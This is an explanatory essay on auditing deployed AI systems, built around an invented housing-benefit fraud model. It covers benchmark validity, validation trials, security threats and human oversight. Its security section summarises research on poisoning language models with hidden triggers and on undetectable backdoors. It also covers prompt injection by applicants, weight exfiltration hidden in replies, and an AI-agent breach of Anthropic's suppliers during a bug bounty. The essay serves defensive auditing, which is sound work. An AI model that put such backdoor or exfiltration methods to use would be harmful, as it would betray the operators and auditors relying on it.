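The outside results broadly confirm Epic's figures, and the new version performed better than the old one everywhere. But a hospital can't work out from Epic's measure alone how many alerts will be false. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of the others. Applied to Michigan, the formula used for the housing office shows that 13% of alerts were correct, as in the table. MetroHealth had the best score but not the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was rarer there.

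The threshold also varied a good deal between hospitals. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that needed 14 but used 37 would miss many patients. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alert that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of the total.

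The sepsis label has the same weakness as the housing office's fraud label. A patient counted as a case only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so the study missed anyone whose sepsis went untreated. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would have turned some flagged patients into recorded cases and made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

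### Do benchmarks for language models measure what they claim to?

A general-purpose language model has no single label to check. Suppose the invented office wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, and the supplier points to high scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The office needs to know whether a high score means the chatbot would give claimants good answers.

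There is often little evidence that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles used statistics to judge whether a difference between models was more than chance. These percentages are approximate, since experts who coded the same article agreed only moderately.

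One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) points out that a "poetry" benchmark may never test haikus. The office would have a similar problem with a "customer service" benchmark that contained no questions about rent.

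Researchers can test whether a benchmark measures anything that other benchmarks don't, but their methods may disagree. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) studied four benchmarks that imitate paid work, using 96 model configurations that had scores on these and eight other benchmarks. In one test, the four did not measure an ability of their own beyond the general ability that raises scores on everything, and about half of the variation in general ability tracked how recently the model came out. In the other test, several underlying abilities predicted a model's score on a work benchmark modestly better than one general ability did. But the same was true of the other eight benchmarks, and the advantage reversed with a different kind of prediction method. A supplier's high score on a "work" benchmark may therefore show little more than that the model is new.

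*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) checked common-sense benchmarks against later tasks and found them an uneven predictor.

In programming, researchers have been able to compare a benchmark's automatic scoring with expert judgement. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and automated tests score each fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of such software reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had originally adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were just untidy, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

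The models dated from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. It is better evidence about the tests, which are a proxy for whether the project would accept a change. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that some are, because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped recommending it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes it as increasingly contaminated, which usually means that models saw the test material during training.

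Even a sound benchmark may not describe the product people use, because testers usually send questions to a model through a programming interface, whereas the public types into a chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the programming interface. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that both routes led to the same model, but neither can a customer. The housing office should therefore type real claimants' questions into the chatbot it intends to buy.

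### How to validate a system in use

The simplest method is to test the system at a new site. The auditor decides in advance what will count as a correct answer and which dates to cover, then runs the exact version the site will use on every case from that period. The auditor compares the outputs with what happened, both overall and for particular groups. Wong and colleagues did this at four health systems. Such a test can show how often a system is right about local people, but not whether staff make better decisions with it. Wong and colleagues' study wasn't designed to find out whether the alerts saved lives.

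An operator can also run a new system silently beside the existing process, so that it scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores. This reveals practical problems, such as missing data or too many flags, before they affect anyone. Wong and colleagues ran Epic's old version silently while the new one sent the alerts.

Silent running still leaves many cases without outcomes. Suppose the housing model runs silently for a year and flags 1,864 claims, while officers choose 2,000 to investigate, and 600 claims are on both lists. The office won't learn the outcomes of the 1,264 claims that only the model flagged unless someone investigates them too, as Amsterdam's investigators did in the test without consequences. Because nobody sees the scores, silent running also can't show how people will react to them.

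A controlled trial can show whether the model helps officers find more fraud. The office could randomly assign 20,000 claims to be handled with the model and 20,000 without it. Each half would contain about 200 frauds, so the office could compare how many the officers found without knowing how many they missed. If they found 140 with the model and 100 without it, a gap that wide would occur by chance in only about one trial in 100 if the model made no difference. If they found 110 and 100, a year's claims would be too few to tell whether the model had helped. The office should also record how long honest claimants waited in each half, since a model might find more fraud and still leave them worse off.

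Trials with users can uncover problems that tests of the model alone miss. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned some to use a chatbot and let the rest, the control group, use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. They were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

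Many users left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions. Tests with exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict these failures. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the participants weren't really ill, so the percentages may not apply to today's chatbots and patients. But the trial is strong evidence that a model's good score doesn't establish that people will do well with it.

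A trial covers one version of a system over one period, so operators also need to monitor the system after release, as some laws require. The housing office can count flags each week, and it expects about 36 from 769 claims. If a new form made the model flag 9% of honest claims, the count would rise to about 74, and the office would notice at once. But if fraudsters changed their methods and the model caught only 50% of frauds instead of 70%, the count would fall only from 36 to 34, which is within normal weekly variation. To detect that the model was missing more frauds, the office would have to keep investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. The sample would also help with retraining, because a model that learns only from claims it flagged itself cannot learn about the frauds it misses.

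### Who decides what the right system is?

One objection is that no auditor can settle whether a system is "the right one", because that is a value judgement. Whether finding 280 frauds justifies investigating 1,584 honest people depends on how much one cares about public money and about the people under suspicion. Even Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, who want regulators to rely more on validation where explanations aren't feasible, say that validation should have a normative part as well as an empirical one.

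An auditor can check who judged the specification to be right, on what evidence, and with whose consent. In Amsterdam, officials decided what fairness would mean and gave their reasons. They consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway, and elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. An auditor could establish all this from letters and minutes, and report that the people most affected had refused consent.

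Operators shouldn't guess at that consent. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for realistic guesses. Offering recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

An auditor can also test the factual claims behind a value judgement. Amsterdam's officials defended Smart Check partly because they believed it would reduce unnecessary investigations, and the pilot gave them evidence that it didn't. Anyone who had accepted the project for that reason would have had to reconsider, whatever their values.

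This reply only partly answers the objection. Officials can consult everyone, record every reason and still choose a bad system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thought it was wrong to predict which citizens would misbehave, however carefully the city did it. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. An auditor can look for a record that anyone considered that system, but can't rule that the city should have built it instead.

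## Could someone have tampered with the system or the evidence? (security)

The auditor of the fictional housing office also has to ask whether anyone could manipulate the model, since that can make even a good model fail. The auditor must then check that the evidence is genuine, because false evidence can make a bad model look sound.

### Corrupted data and hidden triggers

Anyone who can change a model's training data can influence what it learns. An employee who edited the outcomes of past claims could teach the office's model to overlook a certain kind of fraud. Large language models are more exposed, because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker may also want the model to misbehave only when a particular phrase or pattern, known as a trigger, appears in the input. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary tests are unlikely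 to reveal the problem. If one claim in a million contained the trigger, a test on 2,995 random claims would have a 0.3% chance of including one.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained 72 models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough even for the largest models, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read),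 or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for the largest models. In this study, 0.1% of the largest models' training text would have been 260 million tokens.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and 13 billion parameters is small by today's standards, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant something dangerous in a leading model. But when Souly and colleagues gave an existing model further training so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests, the number of corrupted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger, but an auditor still can't dismiss the risk just because corrupted documents would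 be a tiny part of the data, and should ask where the data came from and who could edit it.

### Can an auditor find a planted trigger?

In some cases, no auditor could detect tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own cases, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

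"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about models that have been altered so that someone with a secret key can change their output. The first applies to any model that sorts cases into categories. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs, and who doesn't have the key, could not feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The second result is that even an auditor who has all the parameters and the training data can't tell an altered model from an unaltered one. That proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of large language models. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

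Goldwasser and colleagues also consider how the bank could protect itself without detecting the trigger. It could demand proof that the company ran the training correctly, but the company might have tampered only with the random numbers that start the training, so the bank would also have to supply those numbers or get proof that they were random. This suits a company that provides only computing power, but is much harder if the bank also relies on the company's expertise. The bank could also train the model a little further itself, though some planted triggers survive that. Finally, it could add random noise to each application to drown out the slight alteration. It would need to know roughly how large the alteration was, and too much noise would make the model useless for honest applicants.

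A defender has a better chance of detecting a backdoor if the attacker can only corrupt the labels on training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model had to learn the trigger from those examples. A defender who has as many examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not, can therefore repeat the training and get a copy that recognises the trigger about as well as the corrupted model. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker couldn't have taught it to the model either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. However, the defender first needs examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an incident, and the argument doesn't cover triggers that someone writes directly into the parameters.

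If an untrusted supplier trained the model, an auditor can report finding no trigger but cannot rule one out. Because the housing office's model is small, the office can simply train a new one itself, on data it has checked and with its own random numbers. Few organisations could do that with a large language model.

### Misleading inputs and stolen copies

People can also manipulate a model without changing it, through the input they send it. A language model's input may contain instructions as well as information. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses public bodies that use AI to assess grant proposals. Applicants write the text that the model reads, so the system has to resist any instructions they put in it.

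Tests on past claims don't measure how well the model resists deliberate deception. The housing model catches 70% of fraudulent claims, but most of those came from people who didn't know how it worked. Suppose a fraudster could privately score ten versions of a false claim, each with an independent 30% chance of avoiding a flag. The chance that at least one would avoid a flag is 97%. An auditor should therefore ask skilled people to try to deceive the model, and report their success rate separately.

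Anyone who steals a copy of the model can score privately, which is one reason theft matters to an audit even if the original keeps running unchanged. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study an intruder who controls the server running a language model and hides pieces of its parameters (weights) in ordinary-looking replies. They propose checking replies against what the model should have produced, which can also reveal bugs.

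### Is the audited model the one in use?

Suppose the auditor finds in January that version 12 of the housing model meets the 4% limit. In March a contractor installs version 13, which flags 9% of honest claims. The January result is still true of version 12, but it does not apply to the model now scoring claimants, whether or not the contractor meant any harm. The same is true of the comparison between groups of claimants and of any proof about code that the contractor changed.

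The basic defence is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A program reads the whole model file and computes a short number from it, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single parameter produces a different number, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct another file with the same one. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the file that passed the tests and later compares it with the fingerprint of the file on the office's server. Auditors should compute both themselves, since an office that had switched models could send the old number. The fingerprint should also cover the code and settings around the model, because lowering the score at which a claim is flagged could double the number of flags without changing the model file.

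A matching file in June doesn't prove that the same file scored claims in April. To check that, the auditor can draw 59 past claims at random from the log and score them again with the audited version. If another version scored 5% or more of the claims, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample contains one of them, and the auditor will notice if the two versions score it differently. This takes little computation for a small model, which makes it the best method for the housing office. It is harder for a large language model, partly because the auditor needs the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) also points out that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give different results depending on the software and on how the computer groups requests together, and one changed word can change the rest of the reply.

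### Logs that reveal changes

Scoring old claims again works only if the log is genuine. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501, so hiding the change means rewriting every later entry. If the office sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor each evening, even a complete rewrite will produce a fingerprint that doesn't match the auditor's copy. The software can also sign each entry with a secret key, so others can check which machine wrote it.

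An auditor often wants to check a few records without receiving all of them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe commitments, which lock a large amount of data into a short fingerprint and let the owner reveal chosen parts later. A common kind is the Merkle tree, in which the office computes a fingerprint of each record, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains. A year's 40,000 claims need 16 levels. To prove that a particular claim was among them, the office shows the claim and 16 other fingerprints, which take up 512 bytes. If the office hands over the final fingerprint before the auditor chooses 2,000 claims to examine, it can't remove awkward claims afterwards.

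These methods show that nobody has changed the records since the office wrote them, but not that the records were true. If the office's software writes "version 12" while running version 13, every fingerprint will still match. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts from an AI provider, because the customer wants to detect cheating by the provider itself.

### Secure hardware

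Some processors can run a program in a protected area where the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* describes audits that run their safety tests in such an area. Outsiders can confirm which model the auditors tested and that nobody altered the results, without trusting the auditors' computers.

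noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* recommends this as the option available now for showing an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment. But Song notes that it transfers trust to the chip maker, whose secret keys and internal software have to be secure, and that it doesn't extend to some of the specialised AI chips that large providers use. The protection that Nvidia declares for its H100 chip also leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. That is a weakness in an audit, since the operator under examination usually has the machine in its own building or hires it from a company it chose.

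### Proving which model produced a reply

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data in it. A customer can use shortcuts to check the computation without repeating it. A neural network mostly computes long sums, and many proof systems check these sums with a method called sumcheck, which Xia and colleagues explain in general terms.

Let g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10.

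1. The provider claims that the total is 10 and sends 4x + 3, which is the sum over both values of y with x left open. The customer checks that x = 0 and x = 1 give 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The customer picks a random number for x, say 5, for which the formula gives 23. The provider sends g(5, y), which is 13y + 5. The customer checks that y = 0 and y = 1 give 5 + 18 = 23.
3. The customer picks a random y, say 7, for which the formula gives 96, and then works out g(5, 7) directly. It is also 96.

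A provider who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 5x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value. The provider would then have to keep hiding the error until the last step, where the customer computes the true value. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 steps. In a real proof, the last value depends on the secret weights, and the provider proves that this value is consistent with the weights' published fingerprint.

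Anthropic released a working scheme called FlashProve in November 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The largest model it has handled is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives most of the figures below.

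1. The provider converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so that each input has a single correct result.
2. It computes a 6.5 MB fingerprint of the weights and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to do it again.
3. For each request, it runs the whole-number model on the text and produces a proof that the computation used the fingerprinted weights. The proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB.
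4. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the reply. This takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, and the customer needs neither the weights nor a graphics chip.

Generating the proofs takes about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model on the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That is still a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

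A FlashProve proof establishes less than "this model wrote this reply." Solberg explains that by default it checks one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply against a looser criterion. Neither setting checks the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

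The whole-number model also differs from the one that providers normally run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the normal way matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. This isn't surprising, because the two versions' top choices differed at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions in tests on ordinary text. If they differed independently at 7% of positions, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than once in 1,000 attempts. So a normally generated reply that fails the check isn't evidence of cheating. To benefit from the proofs, a provider would have to serve the whole-number version.

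Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, for models of around 30 billion parameters. A proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the housing office used such a model to read its 40,000 claims a year at that length, the proofs would cost about $2,560. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them, six months' worth for the office, would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

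Another way to save money is to prove only randomly chosen parts of the computation. Song does this with the model as providers run it, but at the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a sampled proof for a 70-billion-parameter model, based on a single run.

All these proofs tie a reply to a set of weights, but someone still has to check that those are the weights the auditor examined. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof may establish only that some set of secret weights would give the output. The auditor should therefore compute the fingerprint from the model that passed the tests, or watch the provider do so.

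### Suppliers

An operator also depends on companies it doesn't control. The housing office may have one supplier for its model, another for its servers and several more for the software that holds its emails and records. An intruder who can't break into the office's systems directly may get in through one of these suppliers.

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral was testing Anthropic's systems under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Inc. Russia, drawing on the *Washington Post*, reports that Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside programs Anthropic uses for sales and administration. Cathedral's AI agents then found ways in within 12 hours.

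Cathedral said its agents could reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and internal messages, including some about advanced models. Anthropic said they reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held basic account records and some customers' and partners' contact details. BigBang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm Cathedral's list. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

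Both accounts come from interested parties, and neither company named the suppliers, so outsiders can't check how far the agents got. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic said the intruders did not reach its source code or model weights, and nobody has reported that they changed any records. If that is right, tests of Anthropic's models remain valid. But auditors also rely on approvals, incident reports and internal messages, which companies keep in the same kind of software that Cathedral got in through. An auditor should find out which suppliers could read or change that evidence, and whether the operator could operate temporarily without them. Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

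### Giving auditors access without losing the model

Auditors can find more with deeper access, but each copy of a model given out is another that could be stolen. The right balance depends on how much harm a theft would do. If a fraudster stole the housing model, the office would have to retrain it and perhaps change what it looks for, but that inconvenience hardly justifies refusing an auditor who agrees to keep the copy secure. The weights of a leading language model are worth far more, and whoever stole them could run the model without its owner's safeguards.

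One solution is for the auditor to work on the developer's machines, with a cap on how much data can leave them. Rinberg writes that Anthropic has adopted upload limits of this kind to guard against theft. They work because models are large. At four bits per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 200 GB, so copying it out under a cap of 1 GB a day would take 200 days. An auditor's notes and test results would normally fit within the cap.

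Another approach is to let the auditor ask questions about a model without seeing it. In ZkAudit, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer commits to its training data and weights, and the auditor sends a test in the form of a program. The test might check whether a recommendation system suppresses certain posts. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct, and the auditor learns nothing else about the data or the weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza et al., 2025) lists an image classifier and a recommendation model among those ZkAudit supports, both much smaller than a leading language model.

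ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against corrupted training data. It also requires the auditor to know in advance what to ask. An auditor looking for an unexpected fault usually has to explore the system, follow up odd results and talk to the staff, which is hard to do through prepared programs.

Proofs can leak information too. FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, and Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. Song adds that a provider's inability to produce a proof for a certain reply may itself reveal information about the model's hidden calculations.

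Auditors should have read-only access, because anyone who can change the model could have tampered with it. Their access should expire when the audit ends and be recorded in the same tamper-evident log as everyone else's.

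## Can people still correct or stop the system? (control)

A model that has passed every other check can still go wrong in use, and then people need control over it. Control consists of several abilities that can fail separately, so an auditor should test each one. At the invented housing-benefit office, the tests might look like this:

| Ability | Test at the housing office |
|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | Run a test copy on claims with weekly incomes in the monthly box, and time how long staff take to report a problem |
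| Understanding enough to act | Ask staff what could have caused the fault and what they would do about it |
| Having authority and time to act | Compare the hours officers have with the hours the flags need, and ask whether overturning flags has ever counted against anyone |
| Overriding one output | Put flags that the auditor knows are wrong into the queue, and count how many officers overturn |
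| Returning to an earlier version | Restore the previous model and score old claims with it |
| Shutting down without worse harm | Switch the model off for a day and see whether payments still go out |

If one ability is missing, the others can be useless. For example, an officer who spots a wrong flag within a minute can't help the claimant if the payment software doesn't accept the correction.

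Which abilities matter most depends on the person's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, "on the loop", who watch and step in when needed, and "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall results. The housing officers are in the loop, and their manager, who reads the weekly count of flags, is over it. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was on the loop and had only seconds to act.

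### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
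- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency known as automation bias;
- "correctly interpret" the output;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The list covers most of the abilities in the table, but it doesn't mention returning to an earlier version or how much time an overseer should have. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. That rule is easier to audit than the others because an auditor can count the confirmations.

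These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says one reason was that the harmonised standards, which are meant to help companies comply, were late.

The phrase "correctly interpret" shows why such standards are hard to write. Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that the Act sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be and no method for checking it. A supplier could arguably comply by adding a display meant to highlight the most influential parts of the input, even if the highlighting wasn't faithful.

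A more modest reading is easier to test. To interpret a flag correctly, an officer must at least know how often flags are right. The auditor can ask each officer how many of 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent. The correct answer is about 15, so an officer who says 90 is misinterpreting the output, however the model works. But this reading leaves out knowing what a particular output means, which is what the words most naturally suggest.

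*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of auditing compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that staff have been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but oversight may still not work. Alternatively, an auditor can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and override wrong outputs. This needs expertise in psychology, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after an update or a change of staff.

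Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and turning to experiments if the results aren't clear enough. But a checklist may give a clear result that is wrong. The researchers also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an operator can always argue afterwards that it was the best possible.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

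Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A housing officer makes an error of commission by confirming a wrong flag because the model raised it, and an error of omission by overlooking an obviously false claim because the model didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed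 AI advice, not how they work with a real product. It is still strong evidence that expertise doesn't protect people enough against wrong advice.

People don't always over-rely on AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts its results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. In the paper's own pilot study, participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of them. An auditor therefore can't assume that staff over-rely on a system, and can't find out just by asking how much they trust it.

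Working conditions also affect whether people correct a system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. If the housing officers can confirm a flag with one click but must write a justification to overturn it, the software's design encourages them to confirm.

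*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the system's output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. An explanation such as "the rent on the form is £200 above the rent in the lease" should therefore help a housing officer, who can check it against the lease, whereas "this claim resembles past frauds" gives the officer nothing to check.

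It also helps if people decide before they see the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged first were less likely to follow bad recommendations. The housing office can't easily copy this, because a claim's presence in the fraud queue already tells the officer what the model concluded. It could mix in unflagged claims chosen at random. If it added as many unflagged claims as flagged ones, officers could learn nothing from a claim's presence in the queue, but the queue would be twice as long. The office needs a random sample of unflagged claims anyway to estimate how much fraud the model misses.

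### Oversight rules in government

Governments often rely on human review anyway. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on public-sector AI. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Green also argues that the policies help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by shifting blame to front-line staff. At the housing office, the officer who confirmed a wrong flag would have to answer for it, while the manager who accepted 1,584 wrong flags a year might not.

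Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. It would also give an auditor a specific claim to test, such as "officers overturn at least 80% of wrong flags", instead of a promise that a person decides.

One test before launch would not be enough, because people's habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their earlier habits. It also lists conditions for real oversight, including training with cases where the system is wrong, information at the moment of decision, and no career penalty for overriding the system. An auditor can easily overlook the last condition, because a manager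 may never forbid officers to overturn flags but may judge them on how many claims they close each day.

### The operator of the Uber test car

The 2018 crash in Tempe shows that a person whose main task is to step in can fail to do so. Uber's rules required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering above the steering wheel. The NTSB found that this operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

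The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The NTSB concluded that the operator looked up too late to avoid the collision. She could therefore serve as a safeguard only if she noticed the danger before the software did.

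The investigators saw this as more than one person's failure. They wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that people become more complacent the more reliable it is. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had also weakened several safeguards that might have made up for an inattentive operator. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cabin cameras. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference, although Volvo's simulations suggested it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

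After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and allowed its software to brake even when braking could only soften an impact. An auditor could have found much of the problem beforehand by watching a sample of the cabin videos, whereas reading Uber's instructions to its operators would have suggested there was no problem.

### Fifty wrong flags

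The housing office's policy document, also invented, states that "a trained officer decides every flagged claim". An auditor with a checklist would find the policy, the training certificates and an officer's decision on every flagged claim, and would report that people control the system.

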